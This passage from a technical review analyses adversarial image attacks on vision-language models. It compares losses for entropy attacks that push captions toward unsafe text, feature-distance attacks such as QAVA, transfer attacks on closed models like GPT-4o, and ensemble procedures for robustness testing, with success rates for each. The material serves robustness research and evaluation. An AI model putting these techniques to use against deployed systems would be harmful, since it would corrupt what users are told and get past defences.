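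The difference may not have shown up in CIDEr partly because the scores had little room left to fall. On the scale that He and colleagues use, CIDEr can't exceed 1, so a drop near 0.9 means the attacked captions already score close to zero.

A larger drop in CIDEr doesn't necessarily mean more unsafe captions. He et al. repeated the two entropy attacks with SafeDecoding, a defence that changes how the model selects tokens. Averaged over the three models, MIE lowered CIDEr by 0.41 and made 2.5% of captions unsafe, while EGA lowered CIDEr by 0.34 and made 11.5% unsafe.

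He and colleagues never state which loss their PGD baseline maximised. Their appendix describes it only as a classic gradient-based attack in pixel space. Most untargeted attacks use the likelihood loss, but this one could have used any loss, including entropy, so the PGD row doesn't show how likelihood attacks compare with entropy attacks.

The attack's search method explains little of the gap, so the loss it maximises must matter far more. EGA used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, so He and colleagues also ran their entropy loss with PGD. The unsafe share fell only from 38.3% to 35.5%, and the drop in CIDEr shrank only from 0.87 to 0.83.

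Results on question answering were similar. On 1,000 questions from TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, Qwen's accuracy fell to 5.4% under EGA and 3.7% under MIE. However, more answers were unsafe under EGA (19%) than under MIE (10%).

### How far to trust the unsafe share

The judge first applies rules that catch explicit phrases. If no rule fires, GPT-5 receives the image and caption and classifies the caption as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to choose "unsafe" when a caption is ambiguous and plausibly harmful. The categories it can choose from are broad, including political persuasion and medical misinformation.

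He and colleagues checked the judge against 400 ratings from 20 people. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 between the judge and the majority of the human raters. Agreement among the raters was only slightly higher, at 0.62. About a quarter of the captions the judge flagged were safe according to the raters, and the judge missed about a third of the captions they considered unsafe. These errors partly offset each other, so 35% may not be far off, but it is only a rough estimate.

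The measured unsafe share changes noticeably with the choice of judge. Another set of results in the paper used GPT-4o as the judge and put the unsafe share on Qwen at 42.5% for EGA and 14.0% for MIE. The captions seem to be the same, since the success rates and CIDEr drops match to the last digit. The gap between the attacks is large with either judge.

The two most closely matched attacks in those results are COA, which works on the model's visual tokens and lowered Qwen's CIDEr by 0.882, and EGA, which lowered it by 0.883. The judge labeled 1.5% of the COA captions unsafe, so it wasn't simply flagging captions for being wrong. It could still be biased against odd or ambiguous wording, which an entropy attack might produce more often. The human check doesn't rule this out because it covered only captions from EGA and MIE.

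### Do the uncertain words deserve the weight?

He and colleagues conclude that a small set of uncertain words governs how vulnerable these models are. Their own numbers support a weaker claim. One of their figures shows the largest CIDEr drop when the attack covers the most uncertain 20% of positions, with less damage at 100%. Their table comparing selected with full coverage shows the opposite:

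| Attack on Qwen2.5-VL | CIDEr drop, selected positions | CIDEr drop, all positions | Unsafe, selected | Unsafe, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGA | 0.883 | 0.894 | 34.9% | 30.1% |
| MIE | 0.885 | 0.892 | 34.6% | 11.4% |

Attacking all positions also gave slightly larger drops on the other two models, and it left lower accuracy in every comparison on TextVQA. The differences are mostly small but always in the same direction, so there is no good reason to think that concentrating on a fifth of the words disrupts captions more. Attacking only that fifth does nearly as much damage. This is interesting as a finding about the models, but it saves the attacker little computation, because one pass through the model scores every position anyway.

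The unsafe share rises with selection, tripling for MIE on Qwen but increasing by only five percentage points for EGA. With all positions included, it is 30% for EGA and 11% for MIE. The main difference between these two full-coverage attacks is that MIE also raises entropy inside the model, in the attention weights and internal vectors. Those extra terms may steer the attack away from unsafe wording when they apply everywhere, but this is a guess because He and colleagues didn't isolate them.

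He et al. also attacked one tenth of the positions at a time, ordered by entropy. Attacking the most uncertain tenth made 19 to 24% of captions unsafe, depending on the model. They describe a rapid fall after that, but the rate they give for the middle of the ranking is 20 to 25%, which is no lower. Attacking even the most certain words made 10 to 20% of captions unsafe, several times the rate of the PGD baseline. Raising entropy at almost any position seems to produce unsafe captions, and the choice of words adds to the effect.

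Entropy is also not clearly the best guide to which words to choose. Selecting only the fifth of positions with the highest entropy gave a CIDEr drop of 0.81 and an unsafe share of 28.2%. Selecting only positions whose words had often changed in earlier attacks did slightly better on both, at 0.84 and 30.1%, and combining the two rules gave 0.87 and 34.6%. A word's past changes under attack may provide information that its entropy on the clean image doesn't.

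That uncertain words flip more often doesn't settle the question either, because many of those flips may be harmless.

No experiment explains why raising entropy leads to unsafe text in particular. Part of the reason may be that the entropy gradient gives implausible words a larger share of the upward push than the likelihood gradient does, and unsafe words are implausible in a caption of an ordinary photograph. But this leaves much unexplained, because greedy decoding picks only the most likely token, and a small rise in an unlikely word's probability doesn't make it the most likely.

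### Holding the text still and changing the image

When a caption goes wrong at a later word, the model may still be misled by the image, or it may be misled by the earlier words. He and colleagues tried to separate these causes by generating text from the attacked image, freezing that text, and having the model choose again at the same high-entropy positions with one of four inputs: the attacked image, the clean image, a plain white image, or no image.

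Switching to the clean or white image lowered the share of unsafe results, particularly on Qwen and LLaVA. Removing the image lowered it further, but not to the level of a clean run. The drop was largest on LLaVA and smallest on InternVL. He and colleagues think the image is the main trigger and the text already written carries part of the effect forward.

The part about the text is convincing, though not very surprising. A frozen caption that already describes something violent makes another violent word likely in any language model, with or without a picture. To test whether the attack does anything beyond this, one would need to give the model similar unsafe text from another source and compare the results.

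He and colleagues offer a second, weaker piece of evidence for this spread through the text. They added up the probabilities of words from a list of unsafe terms and found that the total rose at the attacked positions and stayed higher over the next several. But according to their appendix, the model is given the *clean* caption as context at each of these positions, so no unsafe word has entered the text to influence what follows. The measurement instead shows that the attacked image raises the probability of unsafe words at many positions independently.

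Together, the two measurements suggest that an attacked image pushes the caption away from the correct answer at every word, and that each wrong word makes another more likely. An early error would have more later words to affect than a late one, which is a reason to give early words extra weight. Neither the likelihood sum nor the entropy losses do this.

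## Whether the damage reaches other questions and other models

An attack that changes many words of one caption may not affect answers to other questions about the same picture, or the output of a model that the attacker never used. The likelihood loss covers only one prompt and one reference answer on one model. An image could make every word of a caption wrong and still let the model answer correctly whether the photograph was taken indoors. Shared image features make some spread likely, but the amount has to be measured experimentally.

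### One attacked question, fifty asked

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *QAVA*, measured how far the damage spreads from one question to others. They used 32 photographs with 50 questions each from VQA v2, a large set of questions about everyday images, and attacked the open model InstructBLIP with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The model's VQA accuracy was 78.00 on the clean images. Its accuracy over all 50 questions fell to 57.07 after an attack through the language model's loss on just one of them, and to 42.41 after an attack on all 50 at once.

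The model still answered many of the other questions correctly, as the paper argues. But a loss containing only one question caused 59% of the fall that a loss containing all 50 caused, so the damage spread considerably to the other questions.

An attacker usually can't know what the user will ask, so Zhang and colleagues also drew random questions from the 214,354 in the VQA v2 validation set. Most of these have nothing to do with the picture, but the model answers them anyway, and its answer on the clean image serves as the reference. This worked less well, with accuracy at 62.81 for one random question and still at 54.53 for 25.

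### A distance on question-conditioned features

QAVA addresses this problem by removing the answer from the loss. InstructBLIP's vision encoder turns an image into 257 vectors. A smaller network, the Q-Former, condenses these into 32 vectors of 768 numbers each for the language model. The Q-Former also receives the question, so it can extract different information for different questions.

The attack pushes the Q-Former's output away from its value on the clean image. If $f$ is the vision encoder, $Q$ the Q-Former and $q_1$ to $q_N$ the questions used, the attacker maximises

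$$L_{\text{QAVA}}(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{32\cdot 768}\,\bigl\lVert Q(f(x'),q_j) - Q(f(x),q_j)\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

The table compares this distance with the language-model loss. It gives accuracy over all 50 questions, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Questions used in the attack | Language-model loss | Q-Former distance |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 test questions | 42.41 | 44.41 |
| 1 random question | 62.81 | 45.70 |
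| 5 random questions | 58.46 | 43.59 |
| 10 random questions | 57.61 | 44.85 |
| 25 random questions | 54.53 | 44.07 |

The two losses are about equally strong when the attacker knows the questions, but the Q-Former distance is much stronger when the attacker doesn't, by 17 points with one random question and by 10 points with 25.

Zhang and colleagues credit both the new loss and the use of many questions. The right-hand column supports only their claim about the loss, because going from one random question to 25 gains just 1.6 points, and results vary by about one point between runs. Using ten questions written for the specific image also helped little, giving a score of 43.26. Drawing new random questions at every step helped more, lowering the score from 44.85 to 41.14.

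They say they have no explanation for why irrelevant questions work. The attack may mostly damage the encoder's features, which the Q-Former uses whatever the question is, so the question would matter little. Running the same attack with a distance on the encoder's output and no question would test this.

On VizWiz, where each picture has one question, QAVA with ten random questions lowered accuracy from 33.08 to 10.69, about as far as the language-model loss did with the real question (10.48). QAVA's advantage over the language-model loss did not hold on every model, though. On four versions of InstructBLIP, QAVA with ten random questions beat the language-model loss with 25 by roughly 10 to 15 points. On BLIP-2, an older related model, QAVA did better on two versions and worse on the other two.

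The two attacks differ most clearly when the task changes. Zhang and colleagues attacked images using ten random questions and then asked InstructBLIP for a caption. The CIDEr score fell from 160.5 on clean images to 71.4 after the attack on the answers and 16.9 after the attack on the Q-Former's features. A second search method, which penalises the size of the change instead of capping it, gave 92.7 and 13.0 respectively. Attacking the likelihood of short answers therefore leaves much of the caption intact, while attacking the features ruins it even though the feature loss doesn't use the caption.

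Even QAVA doesn't harm accuracy equally on all types of question. With ten random questions, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 94.29 to 73.83, while on questions that call for neither a number nor a yes or no, it fell from 66.98 to 22.11. Guessing must account for part of this gap, since a model without access to the picture should still get many yes-or-no questions right.

### Pushing features away from their clean values

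Attackers had used feature distances before. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) studied models that match images with texts instead of writing text. Cross-entropy needs a logit for each class, and a task such as finding the right caption in a collection has no classes. They therefore maximised the KL divergence between the embeddings of the altered and original images (an embedding is the vector a network produces for its input). Their full method, Co-Attack, also replaces a word in the text and coordinates the two changes so that they don't cancel out.

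One of their tasks, visual entailment, does have classes, which allows a direct comparison. The model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives the success rates of attacks that changed only the image, with a budget of 2/255. The models ALBEF and TCL encode image and text separately before fusing them.

| What the attack pushes | ALBEF | TCL |
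|---|---|---|
| Embedding from the image encoder | 31.8% | 19.0% |
| Embedding after fusion with the text | 42.3% | 32.9% |
| Cross-entropy on the three labels | 77.3% | 72.5% |

If the attacker knows the task and the label, attacking with a loss on the answer can be far stronger than attacking with a distance on features. Attacking the fused embedding is the second strongest option, perhaps because that embedding is closer to the decision. For retrieval, which also uses the separate embeddings, attacking the image encoder worked as well as attacking the fused embedding.

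A distance from the clean features has two properties that the likelihood loss lacks. Take the squared distance for an encoder $f$ and a change $\delta$, and let $J$ be the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at $x+\delta$:

$$\nabla_\delta \lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2^2 = 2J^{\top}\bigl(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\bigr)$$

At $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero, so an attack that starts from the clean image has no gradient to follow. Attackers therefore start with a little random noise. For small $\delta$, the gradient is about $2J^{\top}J\delta$, which favours the directions that the encoder amplifies most.

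Those directions may not be the ones that affect the answer. As an invented example, suppose an encoder has two features and the language model uses only the first. Moving the second feature by 5 gives a squared distance of 25 but doesn't change the text. Moving the first by 2 gives a squared distance of only 4, but might change "cow" to "dog" in the answer. So a large feature distance doesn't guarantee a wrong answer, and neither does a high likelihood loss. Defenders train encoders to keep the same kind of distance small.

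Maximising the feature distance usually damages descriptions badly. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, maximised the mean squared distance from the clean encoder features on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They had four open models describe each image in one sentence before and after the attack, and used a small language model to judge whether the two descriptions had the same content. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the content changed for 93.0% to 99.8% of the images, depending on the model.

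Larger budgets hardly raised these rates, so a useful test would have to use smaller ones. The largest budget was 0.2, which Zini and colleagues count as imperceptible, but *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* calls changes of that size very obvious. All the descriptions answered the same request, so the test doesn't show how the models would have answered specific questions.

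Moving the features towards those of a chosen image was much harder than just displacing them. On Phi-3.5-Vision, the untargeted attack succeeded on 93.0% of the images at 0.05, while the targeted attack succeeded on 2.0%.

Evidence from screenshots is mixed on whether answers that depend on fine detail are easier to spoil than descriptions. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, attacked models that read an instruction and write the coordinates of the right button or text field. They maximised the squared feature distance for 100 steps at 16/255, with access only to the vision encoder. On full-resolution screenshots, the attack reduced the share of elements that UGround-V1 located from 86.8% to about 51%. On low-resolution screenshots, the share fell from 70.2% to about 20%.

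Zhao and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which raised the likelihood of chosen coordinates and required access to the whole model. Against UGround-V1, these succeeded on 9.9% of the full-resolution screenshots. This is weak evidence about which loss is better, because steering a click to one tiny area is harder than making it miss.

### Classifier losses on the vision encoder

An attacker can also target the encoder with a loss that includes text. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* did this in 2023 by treating CLIP as a classifier. The text encoder embeds each candidate label, such as "a photo of a sheep", and the cosine similarities between the label embeddings and the image embedding serve as logits. For captions, the candidates were the averaged human captions of the images.

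Two attacks, PGD and APGD, raised the cross-entropy with a budget of 8/255. A third, in the style of Carlini and Wagner, used the margin loss with $\kappa = 0$. None of the attacks involved the language model. The captioning score is the share of images for which the model's caption was closer to one of that image's human captions than to any other caption in the dataset. The other two rows for each model give accuracy. ScienceQA consists of science questions that often come with explanatory text.

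| Model and task | Clean | PGD | APGD | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | 36.6 | 13.1 | 15.7 | 33.0 |
| LLaVA, VQA v2 | 78.4 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 76.8 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 71.6 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 71.7 |
| InstructBLIP, captions | 37.8 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 27.4 |
| InstructBLIP, VQA v2 | 76.1 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 73.0 |
| InstructBLIP, ScienceQA | 45.1 | 40.7 | 42.8 | 44.9 |

The damage was severe for captions, moderate for questions and slight for ScienceQA. LLaVA's accuracy on VQA v2 fell most on questions beginning with "what", such as "what animal" or "what colour", which tend to concern the object named in the attack. It fell much less on questions beginning with "is", "has" or "can". QAVA's results show a similar pattern, although its loss function does not specify an object, so the form of the question probably matters as well as its subject.

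Much of the apparent robustness on ScienceQA may come from the text, since a model that can answer a question from its text doesn't need an intact image. In a separate test, the models had to name the main object in a picture. Adding one sentence that described the correct object raised InstructBLIP's accuracy under PGD from 21.1% to 66.9%. With a far larger perturbation, accuracy was 71.6%, which makes sense only if the model was mostly relying on the sentence.

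The attacks differed in more than their loss, so the last column doesn't prove that the margin loss is weak. The cross-entropy attacks capped the change to each pixel, while the margin attack had no such cap and penalised the overall size of the change. The search methods also differed. The design doesn't isolate the effect of which part of the model was attacked either, because every attack went through the encoder and there was no end-to-end attack for comparison.

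In a stronger setting, the margin attack left CLIP with the right caption for only 0.9% of images, but LLaVA's captioning score was still 29.8. The ordinary PGD attack left CLIP at 11.8%, and LLaVA's score fell further, to 13.1. How often the encoder picks the wrong text is therefore a poor predictor of what the full model will write. A likely reason is that the margin loss is clamped at zero, so the attack can stop as soon as a wrong text scores slightly higher than the right one, as it did when "puppy" overtook "dog".

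### Access and cost

To compute the likelihood of an answer, the attacker needs the whole model, a prompt and a reference text. QAVA needs the vision encoder, the Q-Former and some arbitrary questions. A loss based on distance in the encoder's output needs only the encoder, which is often a public CLIP network, so the attacker doesn't have to know which language model is attached. Access to the encoder is often enough for the attack to work, which fits with other evidence that the vulnerability comes mainly from the encoder.

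The encoder is also small, with 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked. QAVA never runs the language model, which reduced graphics memory use from 32.6 to 6.3 gigabytes.

Zhang and colleagues report that QAVA with ten random questions took 387 seconds, about 5% of the 7,788 seconds for the language-model loss on 50 questions. Only part of this difference comes from the loss: QAVA took 39 seconds per question and the language-model loss took 156, a factor of four. The remaining factor of five comes from using fewer questions. QAVA was slower than the language-model attack on a single question, which took 208 seconds, but did more damage over the 50 questions.

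So for an attacker who knows the question and has the whole model, using a feature distance as the loss makes the attack little or no stronger, and on visual entailment it would make it much weaker. The advantage of a feature distance is that the attacker doesn't need to know the question.

### Models the attacker never used

Whether an attack carries over to another model seems to depend heavily on how much the two models share. Zhang and colleagues made QAVA images on one version of InstructBLIP and tested them on other models. Like InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 have a Q-Former, and their vision encoders are closely related to InstructBLIP's. LLaVA has no Q-Former and uses a different version of CLIP. The images reduced the accuracy of one BLIP-2 version from 45.64 to 20.15. Images made on that BLIP-2 version itself reduced it to 19.15.

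For captions, attacks made with the same source model lowered MiniGPT-4's CIDEr score from 89.7 to 12.9, but LLaVA's only from 116.9 to 82.3. A model that shares the source model's encoder is therefore hardly unseen for this kind of attack, even if its language model is new. These tests all used the Q-Former distance, so they don't show how well an attack on the answers' likelihood would transfer.

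Attacks on closed models usually combine several encoders to avoid depending on one. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, used three: CLIP, the encoder of a small InternVL3 model, and DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. They joined the three sets of features, along with features of text descriptions, into one vector per image. Apart from a balancing factor, the attacker minimises

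$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{(s_{\text{source}} - s_{\text{target}})/\tau}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{source}}$ is the cosine similarity to the original image's features, $s_{\text{target}}$ is the similarity to those of some other image, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is a two-class cross-entropy with the similarities as logits. As written, it pushes the features away from the original image and pulls them towards the other one, so it isn't a pure distance loss even when the goal is only a wrong description.

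MPCAttack ran for 300 steps on each image with a perturbation budget of 16/255. An untargeted attack counted as successful if a language-model judge scored the similarity between the victim's description of the attacked image and a reference below 0.5. The reference was the victim's description of the clean image for ImageNet and the human captions for Flickr30k. The table gives untargeted success rates for four closed models, all of which now have successors.

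| Victim | ImageNet | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 66.7% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 97.6% | 38.0% |

Li and colleagues suggest that success rates are lower on Flickr30k because each image has five captions from different perspectives, and a single description may not fully cover them. This could explain the low rates for targeted attacks. But untargeted attacks should succeed more often, because an incomplete match lowers the similarity, unless the judge accepts a match with any one of the five captions.

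The rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. CoA, one of the weaker attacks in the comparison, reached 5.1% to 7.4% on three of the closed models on ImageNet, but 36.1% on Claude 3.5. Either Claude 3.5 was unusually sensitive to weak perturbations, or its descriptions often vary enough to score below 0.5 even without an effective attack. Comparing two of its descriptions of the same clean image would help distinguish these explanations.

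In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much lower success rates for captions. They trained a language model to turn a written instruction into a perturbation, and the untargeted version lowers the cosine similarity between clean and attacked CLIP embeddings. At a budget of 12/255, it succeeded on 19.3% of captions on COCO and 19.0% on Flickr30k. X-Transfer, an earlier attack, did better on COCO (21.0%) but slightly worse on Flickr30k (18.5%).

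DarkLLM's network never receives the image it will alter, so its perturbation has to work on any image. MPCAttack optimises a new perturbation for each image, and this difference alone could explain a large gap. DarkLLM's perturbation did much better on CLIP models that Sun and colleagues hadn't trained it on, changing the chosen label for 76.5% of images on average across seven classification datasets. But as with the margin attack on CLIP, a wrong label from an encoder doesn't reliably lead to a wrong caption.

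The two sets of success rates aren't directly comparable either. On Flickr30k, Sun and colleagues report that X-Transfer succeeded on 18.5% of captions, while Li and colleagues report 43.6% for open models and 46.9% for closed ones. The choice of victim models and the rule for counting a success could both contribute to that difference. Neither paper's untargeted results include an attack on caption likelihood, so they are evidence that feature-level losses can transfer, but not that they transfer better than a likelihood loss would from the same source models.

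## Testing robustness: which reference answers and which losses to attack

A robustness test measures a model's score under attack. That score is only an upper limit on how well the model would do against the best possible attack within the same budget, because a better search might find more damaging images. A weak attack therefore makes the model look more robust than it is.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran targeted attacks on undefended LLaVA with a budget of 2/255, using six target sentences and 25 images for each. With 500 iterations of APGD, the model produced the target sentence in 59.3% of cases, and the hardest target succeeded on only 7 of the 25 images. With 10,000 iterations, every attack succeeded. If testing had stopped at 500 iterations, the undefended model would have appeared to resist about 40% of the attacks.

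Weak attacks can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported that changes to the prompt, such as a warning that the image might be adversarial, made undefended models more robust. Malik and colleagues point out that this test used APGD with one reference answer. When they repeated it with a stronger attack that used several references, the prompt changes gave undefended models only marginal gains.

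Even the ranking of two defended models can depend on the attack. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA on OK-VQA at 8/255 with two robust encoders: Sim-CLIP, a hardened version of CLIP, and a robust image classifier. Under the one-reference attack, the two models were nearly level, with accuracies of 22.96 and 23.48. Under the stronger attack, they scored 12.80 and 8.23.

### When several answers are correct

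The choice of reference matters most when a dataset accepts several answers. VizWiz has ten human answers per question, and Schlarmann and Hein noticed that one of them is often "unanswerable" even when other people answered accurately. If three of the ten answers are "unanswerable", a model that gives that reply gets full credit.

Suppose a photograph shows a tin and the question is what it contains. Five people answered "soup", three "unanswerable" and two "can". An attacker picks "soup" as the reference and cuts its probability from 0.60 to 0.04. The table assumes that the lost probability goes to the other answers in proportion. All the numbers are invented.

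| Answer | Credit | Probability, clean | Probability, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| unanswerable | 1 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| can | 2/3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| all others | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The attack raised the likelihood loss from 0.51 to 3.22 but didn't lower the model's score, since the model now answers "unanswerable", which also gets full credit. Attacking "unanswerable" instead would be worse, because it would make the model more certain of "soup".

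Schlarmann and Hein avoided that second mistake by sampling a reference other than "unanswerable" unless more than half of the ten people had given that answer. But their rule doesn't stop the model from switching to "unanswerable", which a damaged picture may well make more likely.

Spelling creates a similar problem on every question-answering dataset. The scorer ignores capitalization and treats "two" and "2" as the same answer, but the loss covers only one token sequence. An attack that makes "two" very unlikely may still leave the model answering "2", which is scored as correct.

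Malik and colleagues' results on LLaVA suggest that such effects are large. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on 500 images from each dataset. "One" means APGD with a single reference answer, and "several" means the stronger attack.

| Dataset | Undefended: clean | One | Several | FARE: clean | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 75.46 | 26.34 | 0 | 67.10 | 35.72 | 19.12 |
| OK-VQA | 56.32 | 8.12 | 0 | 52.40 | 22.92 | 8.08 |
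| TextVQA | 42.86 | 6.52 | 0 | 31.00 | 11.14 | 5.66 |
| VizWiz | 43.55 | 8.94 | 0 | 43.65 | 33.89 | 23.91 |

On VQAv2, the one-reference attack left the undefended model with more than a third of its clean accuracy. Halving the budget to 4/255 raised the accuracy only to 28.40, and on TextVQA the score was slightly lower at the smaller budget, so the budget wasn't what limited the attack. When a larger budget barely helps, the attack probably has a poor objective or a poor search, and here the stronger attack reduced the score to zero on all four datasets.

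FARE, the hardened version of CLIP, looks most robust on VizWiz. LLaVA with FARE kept 78% of its clean accuracy there under the one-reference attack and 55% under the stronger one, compared with 53% and 28% on VQAv2. Replies of "unanswerable" could explain this, but Malik and colleagues don't break the replies down. The undefended model shows no such advantage on VizWiz, so models can't be switching to "unanswerable" automatically when attacked.

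### The ensemble attack, step by step

Schlarmann and colleagues designed their procedure to break undefended models completely at a reasonable cost. COCO and Flickr30k have five human captions per image, and the procedure uses all of them:

1. Attack the image with 100 iterations of APGD at half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. Use one human caption as the reference and start with a step of $\varepsilon$.
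2. Let the model write its own caption for the attacked image and compute the CIDEr score. If this is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k, stop attacking the image. Both thresholds are less than a tenth of LLaVA's clean score.
3. Do the same with the other four captions, on the images that remain.
4. For images that still score above the threshold, find the reference that led to the lowest score. Run a similar attack with that reference at single precision (32 bits), starting from the perturbation it had already produced.

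The final attack, which needs the most compute, therefore runs only on images that withstood the five earlier ones. The second step also partly makes up for teacher forcing. Each attack still optimises the probability of a fixed caption, but the decision to stop or continue depends on the text the model generates.

For question answering, the attacks use the five most frequent of the ten human answers as references, and the procedure drops an image only when its score is zero. It then adds two targeted attacks at single precision, one to make the model answer "Maybe" and one to make it answer "Word". Schlarmann and colleagues found the "Word" attack unnecessary on TextVQA.

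A targeted attack can succeed here because it competes with all the accepted answers at once. Let $t$ be the target answer, including the marker that ends it. If

$$-\log p(t \mid x) < \log 2$$

then $t$ has more than half of the total probability, and all other answers share the rest. Every token of $t$ must also have a probability above one half in its context, so greedy decoding is certain to write it. No value of the loss on "soup" gives a comparable guarantee, since the probability of "soup" could be one in a billion while "unanswerable" is almost certain.

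The drawback is that the attacker must make the model produce one particular text, which is usually harder than making it avoid one. A single short word is an easier target, but the resulting errors may not be very harmful. A user who asks what colour a shirt is and gets the reply "Word" will notice that something is wrong, whereas a wrong colour could be believed. Both replies score zero on VQA accuracy.

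An attacker could also lower all the accepted answers together. If $A$ is the set of accepted answers, the loss would be

$$L_A(x) = -\log \sum_{a\in A} p(a \mid x)$$

In the soup example, $L_A$ rises only from 0.11 to 0.27, consistent with how little the attack has achieved. If each answer is one token, its share of the downward push equals its share of the accepted probability, so "unanswerable" would now receive 79% of the push. This loss needs a list of every acceptable answer, including different spellings. That is feasible for short answers but not for captions, where five human-written sentences are only a small sample of the correct ones.

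### How much the stronger attack changed the results

Schlarmann and colleagues compared their ensemble with the single attack from 2023 on OpenFlamingo, using 200 samples each from COCO and VQAv2. The 2023 attack used one reference and ran for 500 iterations at single precision.

| Encoder and budget | COCO CIDEr, single attack | COCO CIDEr, ensemble | VQAv2 accuracy, single attack | VQAv2 accuracy, ensemble |
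|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, 2/255 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Original CLIP, 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 26.3 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 29.8 | 21.4 |

On captions, the two attacks lead to the same conclusion about the original encoder but very different ones about FARE. OpenFlamingo with FARE has a clean COCO score of 74.1 on the full dataset. At 4/255, it keeps about three quarters of that score under the old attack and less than a third under the new one. The average runtime also fell from 5 hours 8 minutes to 40 minutes.

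The gain can't be attributed to a single cause, because the references, the precision, the restarts and the rule for dropping images all changed together. For questions, the new procedure also includes the targeted attacks. Higher precision can't explain the gain by itself, since the old attack used single precision throughout and the new one uses it only at the end.

Repeated attempts must account for some of the improvement. If each attack had an independent one-in-two chance of breaking an image, six attacks would leave one image in 64 unbroken. The real benefit is smaller because an image that resists one attack is more likely to resist the next. To separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the references, a tester could compare five attacks against one caption, each from a different random start, with one attack against each of five captions, all at the same precision.

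The VQAv2 figures also contain an unexplained difference. At a budget of 4/255, the ensemble reduced the accuracy of OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP to 4.1% in this comparison, but to 0.0% in the main evaluation, which used 500 images. Random sampling is unlikely to produce such a large gap. The two runs may have used different versions of the procedure, perhaps with the targeted attacks in only one of them.

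### Numerical precision

Schlarmann and colleagues describe the single-precision attack as stronger but more computationally demanding. They don't report an experiment that changes only the precision, but there is good reason to expect an effect. The smallest positive number in the standard 16-bit format is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so a gradient entry well below that rounds to zero, and APGD has no gradient sign to use at that pixel.

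As with classifiers, the likelihood loss is most prone to gradients that round to zero when the model is confident. A short answer such as "yes" can easily have a probability near 1, and it contains no other words that could contribute a larger gradient. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before computing the gradient would reduce the number of zeros, but it wouldn't remove the rounding errors that arise earlier, when the model computes the logits.

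Numerical precision may matter more in Malik and colleagues' comparison than in the one on OpenFlamingo, because their one-reference attack ran entirely at half precision while their ensemble finished at single precision. Some of the undefended model's 26.34% on VQAv2 could therefore come from rounding rather than from a switch to another accepted answer.

### Where a margin loss still fits

Schlarmann and colleagues used different losses when they tested CLIP as a classifier. They attacked 1,000 images from each of 14 datasets with two runs of APGD, one on cross-entropy and one on the targeted version of DLR, the rescaled margin loss. The targeted version aims at a chosen wrong class. They note that the untargeted version, which Mao and colleagues used in an earlier evaluation, is weaker.

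At 2/255, the original CLIP's average accuracy on the 13 datasets other than ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 0.0%. The published accuracies combine both attacks, so they don't show how much DLR added. Using both still makes sense for classes because they exclude each other, but captions don't, and the same paper uses no margin loss for them.

Some questions to a vision-language model have the same structure as classification. The answer to a yes-or-no question has one clear alternative, and a multiple-choice question has a short list of them. Let $A$ be the tokens that begin the correct answer, in every accepted spelling, and $W$ the tokens that begin a wrong option. A suitable margin loss is

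$$M(x) = \max_{k\in W} z_k - \max_{k\in A} z_k$$

For a question whose answer is "yes", $W$ would contain "no" and "No". The ordinary likelihood loss on "yes" can rise because the model has switched to "Yes", but this margin rises only if a wrong option becomes more likely relative to the correct one. Once the margin is positive, the model ranks a wrong option above the correct one and no further increase is needed, so the clamp that made the margin loss stop too early on captions is harmless here.

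With four options, the attacker can run a separate attack towards each of the three wrong letters and count the question as broken if any attack succeeds. DLR can't be used with only two options, so Schlarmann and colleagues ran only the cross-entropy attack on PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes.

For a yes-or-no question, the choice of loss may matter less than which spellings count as each answer. If the two options held all the probability, the likelihood loss and the margin between the two options would rank all images in the same order and differ mainly in the size of their gradients. One-word answers, such as colours and numbers, fall in between, because the attacker has to decide whether "grey" is an error when the reference is "silver".

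This approach works only if the model states its answer immediately. A model that reasons for several paragraphs before it writes "B" has no single position at which to compare the options. The attacker could measure the margin after a fixed piece of reasoning, but the attacked model might write different reasoning, which is the same mismatch that teacher forcing causes.

PCAM also shows how a two-class test can mislead. CLIP with FARE probably gives almost every image the same label, which is right about half the time and doesn't change when the image is slightly altered. That would explain why it appears perfectly robust, scoring 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% at both 2/255 and 4/255. (The clean score covers the whole dataset and the others only 1,000 images, which would explain the 0.2-point difference.) The original CLIP scored only slightly higher on clean images, at 52.0%, but fell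 to 0.0% under attack. A test with yes-or-no questions should therefore report how often the model says "yes" before and after the attack.

### What the scores miss

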